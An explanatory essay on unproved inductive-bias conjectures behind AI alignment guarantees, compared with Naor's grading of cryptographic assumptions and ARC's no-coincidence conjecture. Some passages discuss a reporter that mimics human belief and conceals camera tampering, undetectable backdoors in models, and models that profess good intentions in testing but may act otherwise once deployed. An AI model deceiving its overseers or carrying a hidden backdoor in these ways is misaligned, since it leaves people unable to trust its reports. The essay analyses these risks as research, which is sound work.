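# Inductive-bias conjectures as working assumptions for alignment guarantees

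## What is an inductive-bias conjecture, and why do alignment guarantees need one?

An inductive-bias conjecture is a claim about which function a learning method will settle on when more than one fits its training data. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their builders want, relies on several such claims. Some proposals for getting honest answers out of an AI system, or for supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, come with an argument that they will work, and that argument depends on a premise about what training tends to produce. Nobody has proved these premises, so the arguments are only as believable as the premises are. The premises serve as working assumptions, much as the difficulty of factoring large numbers does in cryptography.

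A machine-learning system is a function, which means it gives an output for every input, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph or an answer for a question. To train one, its builders collect inputs together with the outputs they want, called labels, and use an optimization procedure to adjust the numbers inside a model, usually a neural network, until the model's outputs match the labels. The purpose of training is to get a model that also handles unlabeled inputs correctly, and a model that does so is said to generalize. The intended behavior is what the people who built the training data wanted the system to do, including on inputs they could not label. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method choose one function over others that fit the training data equally well. It has many sources in a modern system. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's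 AI Security Institute, lists the optimizer, the architecture, the order of the training material, and the way the system cuts text into units, among others.

### How much the data leave open

Suppose the task is to answer yes or no to each of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, and someone has labelled 600 of them. A function that fits those labels can still give either answer on each of the other 424 strings, so 2^424 functions fit the data perfectly. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general count: with n inputs, k possible outputs and m labelled inputs, exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the labels, and on any unlabelled input they divide evenly among the outputs. In this example, half of the functions answer yes to any given unlabelled string and half answer no, so without some further assumption, the 600 labels carry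 no information about the correct answer.

The no-free-lunch theorems apply this count to learning methods. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. After someone has tasted six kinds, there are four ways the last two could turn out. Any prediction is wholly right in one of these cases, half right in two and wholly wrong in one, so its average error is 1/2. The average is the same for a method that extrapolates sensibly and for one that predicts the opposite of every pattern it sees. David Wolpert's 1996 theorem, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) summarizes it, is that every learner scores exactly 50% on inputs it has not seen, averaged over all yes/no problems.

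That average gives every conceivable labelling the same weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has a reason to do this. Equal weights amount to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep the weaker lesson that any procedure that goes from data alone to conclusions must contain an inductive bias, which is the lesson that matters here. Whether the bias helps depends on the world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula for this. For symmetric measures of error, a learner's performance on new inputs is an inner product of two vectors, which in effect measures how closely the learner's preferences among functions match the functions that actually occur.

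Defining a good bias as a preference for simple functions is not enough, because which function is simplest depends on the language used to describe it. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example using the numbers 0 to 18 with arithmetic modulo 19, where the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Almost everyone guesses f(x) = x, but x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits the same three points and gives 9 at zero. Simplicity is usually measured by description length, the number of bits needed to specify a function in a fixed language, and one could design a language in which the cubic has the shorter description.

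A good track record also cannot settle by itself which bias suits the next problem. Inferring that from past problems is itself a learning problem, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to it, so after any number of solved problems, every possible solution to the next is consistent with the record. Experiments still have value, but anyone who reasons from the behavior of present models to the behavior of later ones assumes that the two resemble each other in the relevant way, and alignment arguments often depend mainly on that assumption.

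### What the standard theorems cover

Once a learner restricts itself to a limited set of functions, learning theory can promise a good deal. The simplest such result is the Occam bound, which Schapire and Sinha (2019), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes from Princeton, prove in a few lines. Let H be a finite class of candidate functions, fixed before the data arrive, and let the m training examples be independent draws from a distribution D. If the learner finds a function in H that fits all of them, and

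m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ that function errs on no more than a fraction ε of new draws from D. The proof runs as follows. A function with an error rate above ε agrees with a single random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives m examples with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are no more than |H| such functions. The chance that any of them survives is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm), and this falls to δ when m reaches the bound.

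Let H contain 2^1000 functions, as many as there are descriptions 1,000 bits long, and let ε and δ both be 0.01. Then ln|H| is about 693.1 and ln(1/δ) about 4.6, and dividing their sum by 0.01 gives roughly 69,800 examples. That is a modest number for 99% confidence of 99% accuracy. Doubling the class adds about 69 examples, because the bound depends on |H| only through its logarithm.

The restriction to H makes the bound useful, and it is an inductive bias. Without it, H would contain all 2^1024 yes/no functions on ten-bit strings, and the formula would require about 71,400 draws, roughly seventy times the 1,024 possible inputs. If every string is equally likely, a learner with that many examples has almost certainly seen every input, leaving nothing to generalize to. The bound also guarantees nothing when no function in H fits the data, which is why so many results assume realizability,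 meaning that the true function is among the learner's hypotheses.

A limitation that matters more for alignment is that the bound covers only error on fresh draws from D, the distribution that supplied the training examples. The proof depends on this restriction, because training eliminates a bad function only if the examples include inputs where it errs. No amount of training data from D will expose a function that errs only on inputs D never produces. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a deliberately trivial example. A network learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. "Cat or dog" fits the data, and so does "cat or dog, with the answer reversed if that pixel is yellow". The two functions disagree on every photograph where that pixel is yellow. No one expects a real network to fail in this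 way, but the classical theorems cannot explain why it doesn't.

Alignment is concerned with such inputs. Some are inputs that nobody could have labelled. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a model that writes a million lines of code too complicated for any person to judge safe or unsafe. Others are a problem because deployment differs from testing. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that alignment is, from a certain perspective, a problem of out-of-distribution generalization, meaning generalization to inputs unlike the training ones. He observed that any model a reputable company releases will already have professed good intentions in testing, and that the open question is whether it will act on them afterwards. He asked how anyone could tell, when hardly any theorems describe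 what a model does on prompts unlike those it trained on.

Results in domain adaptation bound the error on new data by the training error plus a term for how well the class of candidate functions can distinguish the new data from the training data. The bound is useful only if that term is small, and Aaronson and colleagues judge this condition too strong for nearly every case of practical interest. Changing a single pixel can push the term to its maximum and make the bound vacuous.

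### Guarantees of the form "if A, then X"

A conditional guarantee is a result of the form "if assumption A holds, the system has property X", and it is only as useful as A is credible. Aaronson and colleagues give an example. Suppose that each input consists of n features, that the correct answer depends on at most k of them, and that the learner considers only functions of at most k features. Suppose also that the training data and the new data have the same joint distribution over the features that the correct function and the learned function use. Then, with enough training examples, the learned function has, with high probability, an error of at most ε on the new data, no matter how much the rest of the distribution has changed.

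The clause about the features that the *learned* function uses is necessary. Suppose the correct answer is the bit x₁, and another bit x₂ is 0 throughout training. A learner that picks "x₁, reversed when x₂ is 1" fits every training example but gets every answer wrong once x₂ is always 1. Whether the system will generalize therefore depends on which features training picked out, and the training labels don't determine that, since both functions fit them. A preference for functions of few features would lead to the correct choice in this case, but the theorem takes as given whether a particular neural network has that preference.

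Several hoped-for guarantees in alignment have the same shape, with premises that are a good deal harder to make exact:

- If reporting what an AI system represents as true is simpler than imitating what a human would believe, then a training method that favours simple functions will yield honest answers even about things no human can check.
- If a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels learns what the supervisor meant rather than the supervisor's mistakes, then people can safely train systems more capable than themselves.
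- If many kinds of learner come to use the same summaries of the world, human concepts among them, then people can locate those concepts inside an AI system and give it instructions or check its plans in terms of them.
- If the truth lies among the hypotheses that a learner considers, then theorems that limit the learner's errors apply to the learner in the world it actually inhabits.

The conjecture about honest answers shows why a premise of this kind is hard to avoid. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond and can predict what the security camera will show. The designers add a component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening, and train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers according to what the predicting system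 represents as true. Another, the human simulator, answers whatever a person would believe on seeing the footage. If people make no labelling errors, the two agree on every training question, but they give different answers when a thief tampers with the camera too cleverly for anyone to notice. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which of the two gradient descent, the standard training procedure, would find. An argument that the reporter will reveal the theft therefore needs a premise that excludes the human simulator, and the labels in this example cannot provide it.

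Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that careful testing cannot replace the premise, because two networks that perform equally well on the training data may compute their outputs in essentially different ways and so behave differently in new situations. They add that the bias may favor the wrong function. If training favors simple solutions and the intended behavior is complicated, it could produce a simple and dangerous alternative instead. Knowing the inductive bias therefore doesn't support a guarantee until someone has also shown that the bias favors the intended behavior.

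### What training finds and what no algorithm can do

Theoretical work on AI also borrows a different kind of assumption from cryptography, that certain computational problems are hard. Aaronson mentions a 2022 paper in which Goldwasser and colleagues argue that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in certain machine-learning models if particular problems are hard. One such problem is planted clique, the task of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. He notes that other researchers have since raised technical issues with the paper. A hardness assumption is that no efficient algorithm solves a problem, whereas an inductive-bias conjecture is about which function a particular family of training procedures selects from the many it could have selected.

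A single fast algorithm would permanently refute a hardness assumption, but changing a model's optimizer or architecture doesn't affect whether the assumption is true. An inductive-bias conjecture may hold for one generation of models and fail for the next. Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman models could develop inductive biases qualitatively different from those of the models they studied.

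An inductive-bias conjecture is also hard to refute, because nobody knows the right answer in the decisive cases. Experimenters work around this by withholding answers they do know. Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model and kept the true labels for scoring, so they could see where the stronger model repeated the supervisor's errors and where it did better. Such experiments can provide evidence against a conjecture in the substitute setting. Applying the result to people supervising a superhuman system also requires assuming that the small model's mistakes resemble human ones closely enough, which Burns and colleagues list among the places where their analogy may fail.

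## How does cryptography judge whether an assumption can be tested?

Cryptographers also build on unproved assumptions, and their way of grading them can be applied to alignment conjectures. Almost every cryptographic system is secure only if some computational task takes an attacker too long. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, cannot yet prove that the tasks in use are hard, so cryptographers argue by reduction. A security reduction is a procedure that converts any successful attack on a system into a solution to some other problem, such as factoring large numbers. It proves that either the system is secure or the assumption that the other problem is hard is false.

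Such a proof can be correct and still give no reason to trust the system. *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) opens with a story in which a cryptographer, Alice, tells her colleague Bob that she has designed a signature scheme, a way to attach to a message a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Her scheme uses a new function f, which anyone can compute but only the key's holder can reverse, and a new hash function h, which condenses a message into a short string. To sign a message m, the holder reverses f on h(m). Alice assumes that someone who has seen many signed messages still cannot produce the signature for a new one. Bob wonders whether this is any weaker than assuming that the scheme is secure. If it isn't, Alice's proof assumes the security it was meant to establish.

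Twelve years later, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) complained in *Cryptographic Assumptions* of a sharp increase in new assumptions, some of them hard to separate from the constructions that used them. Their main principle is that a hardness assumption should be independent of the construction it supports. Factoring satisfies this because people can state the problem and work on it without knowing any particular signature scheme, and every failed attempt is evidence for all the schemes that depend on it. By contrast, only people interested in Alice's scheme have a reason to attack her assumption.

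### A public challenge

Even if an assumption is independent, there may be no clear way to find out that it is false. Naor proposes grading an assumption by how hard it would be to show other people that it is false.

He states a hardness assumption with three quantities: the size n of the problem instance, a time limit t and a success probability ε. The assumption holds if no program that runs within time t succeeds with probability above ε on instances of size n. The probability covers both the random choice of the instance and the program's own random choices. For example, a factoring assumption with n = 1,024 bits, t = 2^80 steps and ε = one in a million is that no program taking at most 2^80 steps has more than a one-in-a-million chance of recovering two random 1,024-bit primes from their product. A program that exceeds that probability within the time limit is called an adversary, and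 the assumption is false if one exists.

Naor then imagines a public contest with the following parts:

- The challenge is a puzzle that the designer of the system draws at random from a known distribution and publishes. After that the designer does nothing more, which Naor calls "send-and-forget".
- The verifier is a procedure that takes the puzzle and a proposed solution and accepts or rejects. Ideally it uses no secret information, so that anyone can run it.
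- The falsifier is a program that solves the puzzle.
- The failure bound δ is the largest tolerable chance that the puzzle turns out to be unsolvable even though the assumption is false.

If an adversary can break the assumption, there must also be a falsifier that can solve a random challenge with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in t and 1/ε (growing no faster than some fixed power of those quantities). Conversely, anyone who can solve the challenge must be able to use that ability to break the assumption. Otherwise, a designer could publish a puzzle whose solution had no bearing on the assumption.

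A falsifier must succeed more often than an adversary needs to. An adversary refutes the assumption by succeeding slightly more often than ε, which may be very rarely. Naor requires more of a falsifier because he wants people to take up the challenge, and few would if a genuine break won the contest only once in a million attempts.

His classes differ in how much work it takes to create a challenge and check an answer:

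| Class | Permitted cost of creating the challenge and checking an answer | Naor's example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Polynomial in n, log(1/ε) and log(1/δ) | Factoring |
| Falsifiable | May also grow with 1/ε | RSA |
| Somewhat falsifiable | Checking may also grow with the falsifier's running time, so the verifier may run the falsifier's program | Difference RSA |
| None of these | No suitable challenge known | Knowledge of exponent |

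Going from log(1/ε) to 1/ε is a large increase. If ε is 2^−40, log₂(1/ε) is 40, while 1/ε is about 1.1 trillion.

### Rare weak instances

Even factoring, which looks like the easiest case, can't be tested reliably by publishing one product N of two random primes and asking for the primes if weak instances are rare. Suppose the permitted probability of success, ε, is one in a million, and somebody has a program that factors only two products in every million. The assumption is false, because the program succeeds with twice the permitted probability. But the program would almost certainly fail to factor a single published N, so nobody would win the contest.

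The challenge therefore needs amplification, which gives the falsifier many instances to choose from. The designer could publish five million random products and ask for the factors of any one of them. About ten would be weak, and the chance that none would be is about 1 in 22,000. But with primes of 1,024 bits, the list would take up more than a gigabyte and would grow in proportion to 1/ε.

Naor shortens the challenge with a random hash function whose values on any two different numbers are independent. The designer publishes the function and one target value, and a solution is any pair of n-bit primes whose product hashes to the target. The numbers that hash to the target form a pool large enough to be likely to contain some that the falsifier's program can factor. Many numbers in the pool are not products of two n-bit primes, but such products are common enough among numbers of that length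 for the challenge to work. The falsifier lists the pool, which this kind of hash function makes easy, and tries the program on each number. Someone with no factoring method could only guess primes, and the hash has far too many possible values for their product to be likely to hit the target. Publishing about log(1/δ) such targets and asking for a solution to any one of them reduces the chance of failure to δ. The verifier only has to test two numbers for primality, multiply them and apply the hash.

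Some problems need no such device because they are random self-reducible, meaning a solver can turn any instance into a random one and use its solution to solve the original. One example is the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x given g and g^x in a suitable system of arithmetic. The solver multiplies g^x by g^r for a random r, finds the exponent x + r, and subtracts r. A program that solves a small fraction of instances can therefore solve any given instance after enough attempts.

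The RSA problem is to find a number a such that a^e leaves remainder s when divided by N, given N, e and s. With N = 35, e = 5 and s = 33, the answer is 3, since 3^5 = 243 = 6 × 35 + 33. The hashing trick from the factoring contest does not work here, because the two primes that solve that contest also prove that the number had the proper form, while a root modulo N proves nothing about how N was made. Naor's designer therefore has to generate about 1/ε proper keys, publish them all and accept a root for any one of them. This makes RSA falsifiable but, as far as Naor could tell, not efficiently falsifiable.

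In Difference RSA, the adversary must find x and y such that x^e − y^e equals a given D modulo N, after seeing as many other such pairs as it asks for. It chooses the first member of each of those pairs during the attack, so no list published in advance could contain everything it might request. To test the assumption, the verifier has to obtain the falsifier's program and run it about 1/ε times, each time with a new N whose factors the verifier knows, so that it can answer the requests. Naor regards running other people's programs as a last resort. The claim "this signature scheme is secure" is also only somewhat falsifiable, because a forger may choose which messages to see signed. A proof that bases a signature scheme on factoring is therefore progress by Naor's standard, because it replaces that claim with an assumption that is efficiently falsifiable.

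### Assumptions about what a program knows

Knowledge-of-exponent assumptions fit none of the three classes. The simplest, which Ivan Damgård introduced, is called KEA1. A program receives g and g^a, where a is secret, and must return a pair (C, Y) with Y = C^a. It can do this by picking a number c and returning C = g^c and Y = (g^a)^c. With arithmetic modulo 23, g = 2 and a = 3, the program receives 2 and 8. If it picks c = 4, it returns 16 and 2, which is a valid pair because 16^3 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 23. KEA1 assumes there is essentially no other way, so any program that returns such a pair must in some sense know c. Cryptographers define "know" using an extractor, a second program that receives the same inputs and returns c. Under KEA1, every efficient program that returns valid pairs has an efficient extractor.

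A public challenge cannot refute KEA1 because the assumption has the form "for every program there is an extractor." The factoring assumption is that no efficient program can factor large numbers, so a single program that does so would refute it, and anyone could check the program's output. To refute KEA1, someone would have to present a program and then show that none of the infinitely many possible extractors works for it. Submitting a program that returns valid pairs would not be enough, because an extractor that nobody has thought of might exist. Naor finds the same difficulty in the definition of a zero-knowledge proof, a protocol that convinces a verifier of a statement without revealing anything else. The definition requires that for every cheating verifier there is a simulator that can reproduce the conversation without the prover's help.

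Such assumptions can sometimes be refuted, although they are commonly called unfalsifiable. *The Knowledge-of-Exponent Assumptions and 3-Round Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Bellare and Palacio, 2004) refuted a variant called KEA2. In this variant, the program receives g, g^a, g^b and g^(ab), and must return (C, Y) with Y = C^b. It can do this by raising either g and g^b or g^a and g^(ab) to some power c. KEA2 was the assumption that these are the only ways, so that an extractor can always find a c for which g^c = C or (g^a)^c = C.

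KEA2 does not account for programs that combine the two. A program can return C = g·g^a and Y = g^b·g^(ab), which is a valid pair, apparently without knowing a suitable c. To prove this, Bellare and Palacio considered what an extractor for this program would accomplish. Since C = g^(1+a), an extractor that returns c with g^c = C reveals a, which is c − 1. If it instead returns c with (g^a)^c = C, then ac = 1 + a, so a is the inverse of c − 1 modulo the order of the group (the number of distinct powers of g). Someone given only g and g^a could therefore choose b, compute g^b and g^(ab), run the extractor and calculate a from c. This would solve the discrete logarithm problem efficiently, so if that problem is hard, KEA2 is false.

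The refutation has to assume that discrete logarithms are hard, because if they are easy, an extractor can compute the logarithm of C and KEA2 is true. Naor counts this assumption as efficiently falsifiable, so it is a good one by his standard. Anyone who still believes KEA2 must believe that a fast algorithm for discrete logarithms exists, and that belief can be tested publicly.

Bellare and Palacio repaired the assumption by allowing for combinations. Under their KEA3, the extractor returns two numbers c₁ and c₂ with C = g^(c₁)·(g^a)^(c₂). They also proved that KEA3 implies KEA1, in which they found no weakness. Their example makes the lack of a public challenge seem less serious, since mathematicians can still check whether an assumption contradicts something better established. But it also shows that, without such a challenge, a flaw can go unnoticed while other results depend on the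 assumption. Hada and Tanaka had introduced KEA2 in 1998 to support a three-message zero-knowledge protocol, one of the few positive results on a hard open question. The flaw is easy to see once someone points it out, and Bellare and Palacio were surprised that nobody had noticed it before. They recovered the result under KEA3, after also fixing a small error in the protocol.

### What falsifiable assumptions cannot deliver

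Cryptographers still use knowledge assumptions partly because of a theorem Gentry and Wichs published in 2011. It concerns succinct non-interactive arguments, or SNARGs. In a SNARG, a prover holds a witness, a piece of evidence that a statement is true, such as the solution to a large puzzle. The prover wants to convince a verifier by sending one message much shorter than the witness. Both parties have a common reference string, which someone honest generated beforehand. The argument is sound if no efficient prover can get the verifier to accept a false statement.

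*Gentry-Wichs Is Tight* (Lipmaa and Pavlyk, 2021) clearly explains the theorem's scope, although the new construction it proposes later turned out to be flawed. Gentry and Wichs showed that no black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption can prove that a succinct argument for a hard class of statements is adaptively sound. A black-box reduction may run an attacking program and look at its outputs but may not examine its code. A class is hard if its true and false statements are difficult to tell apart. An argument is adaptively sound if it stays sound even when a cheating prover chooses the false statement after seeing the reference string.

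In this theorem, "falsifiable" means that a challenger can efficiently decide whether an adversary has broken the assumption, which is a looser definition than Naor's. Difference RSA, for instance, qualifies because a challenger who knows the factors of N can answer the adversary's requests and check its final pair. The looser definition makes the theorem stronger because the theorem then rules out reductions to a wider set of assumptions.

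The theorem does not show that succinct arguments are insecure or nonexistent, and dropping one of its conditions can make a proof possible. Among arguments based on falsifiable assumptions, Lipmaa and Pavlyk list some that are not succinct and others that are succinct but cover only statements a computer can decide quickly on its own. With knowledge assumptions, cryptographers obtain succinct, adaptively sound arguments for all of NP, the class of statements whose witnesses are quick to check. *Universal SNARGs for NP from Proofs of Correctness* (Jin, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) describes another way around the barrier. Some constructions achieve adaptive soundness by using indistinguishability obfuscation, if certain falsifiable assumptions hold in an exponentially strong form. This kind of obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same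 size a scrambled version came from. However, it currently needs a combination of three specific hardness assumptions, and nobody has based it on falsifiable assumptions that are believed to withstand quantum computers.

For some time it was unclear whether a similar barrier exists when the cheating prover must fix the false statement before seeing the reference string. Chen and Jin (2026), in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS*, found one under narrower conditions. Their result applies to reference strings much shorter than the witness. For ordinary SNARGs, it rules out polynomial-time black-box reductions that query the adversary a number of times that is fixed in advance and does not grow with the statement. The result depends on the unproved assumption that certain very strong pseudorandom generators exist. Chen and Jin observe that the soundness proofs of all known SNARGs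 from standard assumptions of ordinary, polynomial strength use a single query, so the result rules out the type of reduction cryptographers have been using.

### Relying on an assumption without a challenge

Cryptographers have good practical reasons to accept assumptions that score badly on Naor's scale. Common block ciphers, the fast methods that encrypt most data, do not seem to rest on any assumption simpler than "this cipher is secure", which is only somewhat falsifiable. Yet they run several orders of magnitude faster than schemes based on efficiently falsifiable assumptions. Naor called designing a competitive block cipher with a short, meaningful challenge the most outstanding problem his classification raises. He also acknowledged that the classification does not account for history, although a long record of failed attacks is a major reason to trust any assumption. Knowledge assumptions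 can be defended on similar practical grounds. Lipmaa and Pavlyk describe the succinct arguments that depend on them as the most popular kind for NP, and cryptocurrencies need short proofs.

In *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, notes from a panel discussion in December 2013, Oded Goldreich grants that someone who must deploy a system within a few years has to choose an assumption by weighing risk against cost. Theorists, he argues, should instead keep assumptions distinct. They should write "We have primitive P, assuming A", never just "We have primitive P", unless the assumption is obvious to every reader, and even then the theorem must state it. He views cryptography as a directed graph in which the points are assumptions and constructions and the arrows are proved implications. He is stricter still about idealized models, such as the random oracle model, in which designers analyze a scheme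 as if its hash function were perfectly random. He treats a proof in such a model as a sanity check. A design that fails is certainly bad, but one that passes has only been shown to be "not insecure" in the model.

Ran Canetti, speaking at the same event, emphasized the reduction instead. In *It's Not The Assumption, It's The Reduction*, Canetti (2013) asks what would happen if someone proved that P = NP, which implies that a fast factoring algorithm exists, but the proof gave no hint of the algorithm. The assumption that factoring is hard would be false. A reduction from factoring to breaking a scheme would be as valuable as before, because any method of breaking the scheme could still be converted into a factoring method that nobody has. Hash functions are already in a similar position. Any function that compresses its inputs sends some pair of them to the same output, so there is a short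 program that prints such a pair. The assumption that no such program exists is therefore false for every fixed function, and users are protected because nobody knows how to write the program.

Canetti's argument is less reassuring about knowledge assumptions. A complete reduction is a procedure that turns an attack into a solution. But a reduction that uses a knowledge assumption needs an extractor to supply a number at one step, and nobody has said how to build the extractor. Canetti calls these assumptions "holes" in a reduction that cryptographers fill with outside advice. Other critics object that the assumptions presuppose an ability to reverse-engineer any adversary. Bellare and Palacio accept this criticism and say that their refutation of KEA2 exposed a different kind of problem.

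The main theoretical objection to knowledge assumptions is that people may learn nothing from an attack on a system that relies on them. When a scheme's security follows from the hardness of factoring, either the scheme is secure or the attacker has found a remarkable factoring algorithm. Jin and colleagues call this "win-win" guarantee the gold standard that knowledge assumptions fail to meet. Breaking a scheme that depends on KEA1 shows that some program has no extractor, which doesn't solve any problem people already cared about.

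Hsieh, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems*, try to defend a new assumption by this standard. They construct succinct arguments for all of NP from two established cryptographic assumptions, a standard assumption about removing randomness from algorithms, and a new premise about the limits of proof. The new premise concerns tautologies, which are logical formulas that are true in every case, and Extended Frege, a standard formal system for proving them. Researchers have long tried and failed to show that some tautologies have no short proofs in this system. The premise is, roughly, that no one can give a checkable certificate that particular tautologies lack such proofs and also prove the certificate reliable within a certain weak theory of arithmetic. If the premise is false, then Alexander Razborov's 2015 challenge to derive such a result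 from computational hardness assumptions has a surprisingly simple solution. Hsieh and colleagues think this is probably too good to be true.

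## What would make an alignment conjecture testable?

Alignment conjectures rarely come in a form that Naor could grade. "Honesty is simple" names no puzzle and no probability of success, so two researchers can look at the same experiment and disagree about whether it counts against the claim. The cryptographic criteria still suggest what to ask of such a claim:

1. Are its terms defined?
2. Over which models, data and training methods does it range?
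3. What observation would refute it?
4. Can someone check that observation without already knowing the answers that humans cannot supply?
5. Does a result at today's scale bear on larger systems?

Naor's scheme already requires exact terms, a stated range and a way to refute the assumption, and his verifier does the checking. The scheme doesn't treat scale separately, because a factoring assumption specifies the size of the numbers it covers.

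### Making "honesty is simple" testable

The slogan can mean that a direct translator, a reporter that answers according to what the predictor represents as true, has a shorter description than a human simulator. It can also mean that training tends to produce a direct translator. A guarantee needs the claim about training. The claim about description length supports it only if training favors short descriptions, which needs a separate test.

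To test the claim about training, experimenters need to know more than the people who supply the labels. Suppose they build a computer simulation of the diamond in its vault and train a predictor on the simulated camera footage. They then train a reporter to answer "Is the diamond still there?", using only scenes where the camera shows the truth. In other scenes, a simulated thief has tampered with the camera, and anyone who saw only the footage would answer wrongly. The experimenters can look up the right answer because the simulation keeps track of the diamond. A testable version of the slogan might then be:

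> For any predictor with 100 million to 10 billion parameters trained on this simulation with the published recipe, the published method produces a reporter that gives the true answer in at least 95% of scenes with a tampered camera. This holds in at least nine out of ten training runs.

The numbers are arbitrary, but specifying them makes the claim falsifiable. A reporter whose true accuracy is 90% will almost never score 95% or higher on 1,000 independently drawn scenes, because the standard error of its score is about one percentage point.

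A defender of the conjecture could still explain away a failure by arguing that the predictor may never have computed the diamond's location, in which case an honest reporter would also give wrong answers. To check this, the experimenters can train another reporter on the true locations, including scenes with tampered cameras. If it gets 99% of new scenes right, the predictor's internal state contains enough information to locate the diamond. The defender could still reply that this reporter did some of the computation itself, and that the predictor did not represent the location in any usable form. The conjecture therefore also needs a definition of "represents as true", which is harder to write than the rest.

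Anyone with enough computing power could check a reported failure by rerunning the training recipe. This resembles Difference RSA on Naor's scale, in that the verifier has to run the falsifier's program, but here the program trains a neural network.

The precise version of the conjecture covers only one simulated vault and a limited range of predictor sizes, while the guarantee people want covers predictors that have learned facts no experimenter can check. To apply to those predictors, the conjecture would have to include a trend, for example that the share of true answers does not fall as predictors grow. Results from each new generation of models could then refute the conjecture, but they could not confirm that the trend would hold for the next generation.

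### Where the comparison with cryptography breaks

The wording of a conjecture can make it impossible to test by experiment. "For every predictor there is a simple honest reporter" has the same form as the knowledge-of-exponent assumption KEA1, under which every program that returns valid pairs has an extractor. To refute the conjecture, someone would have to find a predictor and show that every simple reporter for it is dishonest. If "simple" means a description of at most 1,000 bits, there are about 2^1001 candidates, and a training run that ends in a dishonest reporter eliminates only one of them. The version about the vault avoids this problem because it names the procedure that has to find the reporter, so a single predictor on which that procedure fails would refute it.

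Even a carefully worded alignment conjecture would differ from cryptographic ones in other ways. Cryptographic systems have a security parameter, such as the length of the numbers an attacker must factor. Someone who worries about faster computers can choose longer keys, and the computation needed for the best known attack grows much faster than the computation needed to use the system. Builders of AI models have no similar parameter they can raise to get more assurance. Model size doesn't serve this purpose, because builders increase it to make models more capable, and a larger model might be either more or less likely to yield an honest reporter.

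Cryptographers also choose problems whose solutions are easy to check, while alignment conjectures matter most where nobody can check the answers. The simulated vault is only a substitute for those cases.

Finally, anyone can attack a hardness assumption with any algorithm, but an inductive-bias conjecture concerns only one family of training methods. Building a dishonest reporter by hand doesn't refute the conjecture, because everyone agrees that dishonest reporters exist. Only people who can run the specified training can attack it, and only a handful of companies can do so for the largest models.

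### The no-coincidence conjecture

*A computational no-coincidence principle*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains a conjecture far more exact than "honesty is simple". ARC is a non-profit that tries to explain mathematically why neural networks behave as they do. The conjecture is in complexity theory and does not address which function training selects. ARC's research depends partly on the belief that trained networks have explanations, and ARC says it might change direction if the conjecture were refuted.

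The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they could not prove it. ARC used reversible circuits to give "coincidence" and "reason" exact meanings. Such a circuit converts 3n bits into 3n bits through a series of small gates. Another gate could undo each of these, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

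A circuit without special structure is extremely unlikely to have P. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of them has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does is roughly e^(−2^n). For n = 20, about a million of these inputs should produce such an output, and the chance that none does is around 10^(−455,000). ARC's recipe for a random circuit uses n² layers of n gates, with each gate drawn from the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. For n = 20, this recipe can produce fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, so not even one of them should have P by chance. Yet some circuits do have P, such as the one that flips every bit, which turns final zeros into ones.

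The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that receives a reversible circuit C and a string of bits π, called the advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every C that has P, there is some advice π, with length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1, meaning that V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such advice exists.

The advice is meant to describe the structure that gives the circuit its property. For the bit-flipping circuit, the advice could be that every wire passes through a single NOT gate, which V can easily check.

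The 99% clause allows V to accept some circuits that lack P, provided they are rare among random circuits. V needs this freedom. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n. For each setting of the first n bits, only 2^n inputs matter, and they behave the same way for every setting. Each has a 2^(−n) chance of violating P, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has P. The unchanged bits may be the only structure to point out, in which case V will also accept many similar circuits that lack P.

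Without this freedom, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. Statements in coNP have short, checkable disproofs when they are false. "C has P" belongs to coNP because a single input that breaks the rule disproves it, and the Alignment Research Center shows that it is as hard as any statement in that class. Given any circuit D that takes n bits and outputs yes or no, one can build a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, that changes nothing if D(x) is yes and flips every bit of z if D(x) is no. The new circuit has P exactly when D never outputs yes. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks P, its advice would therefore provide short proofs for every true statement in coNP.

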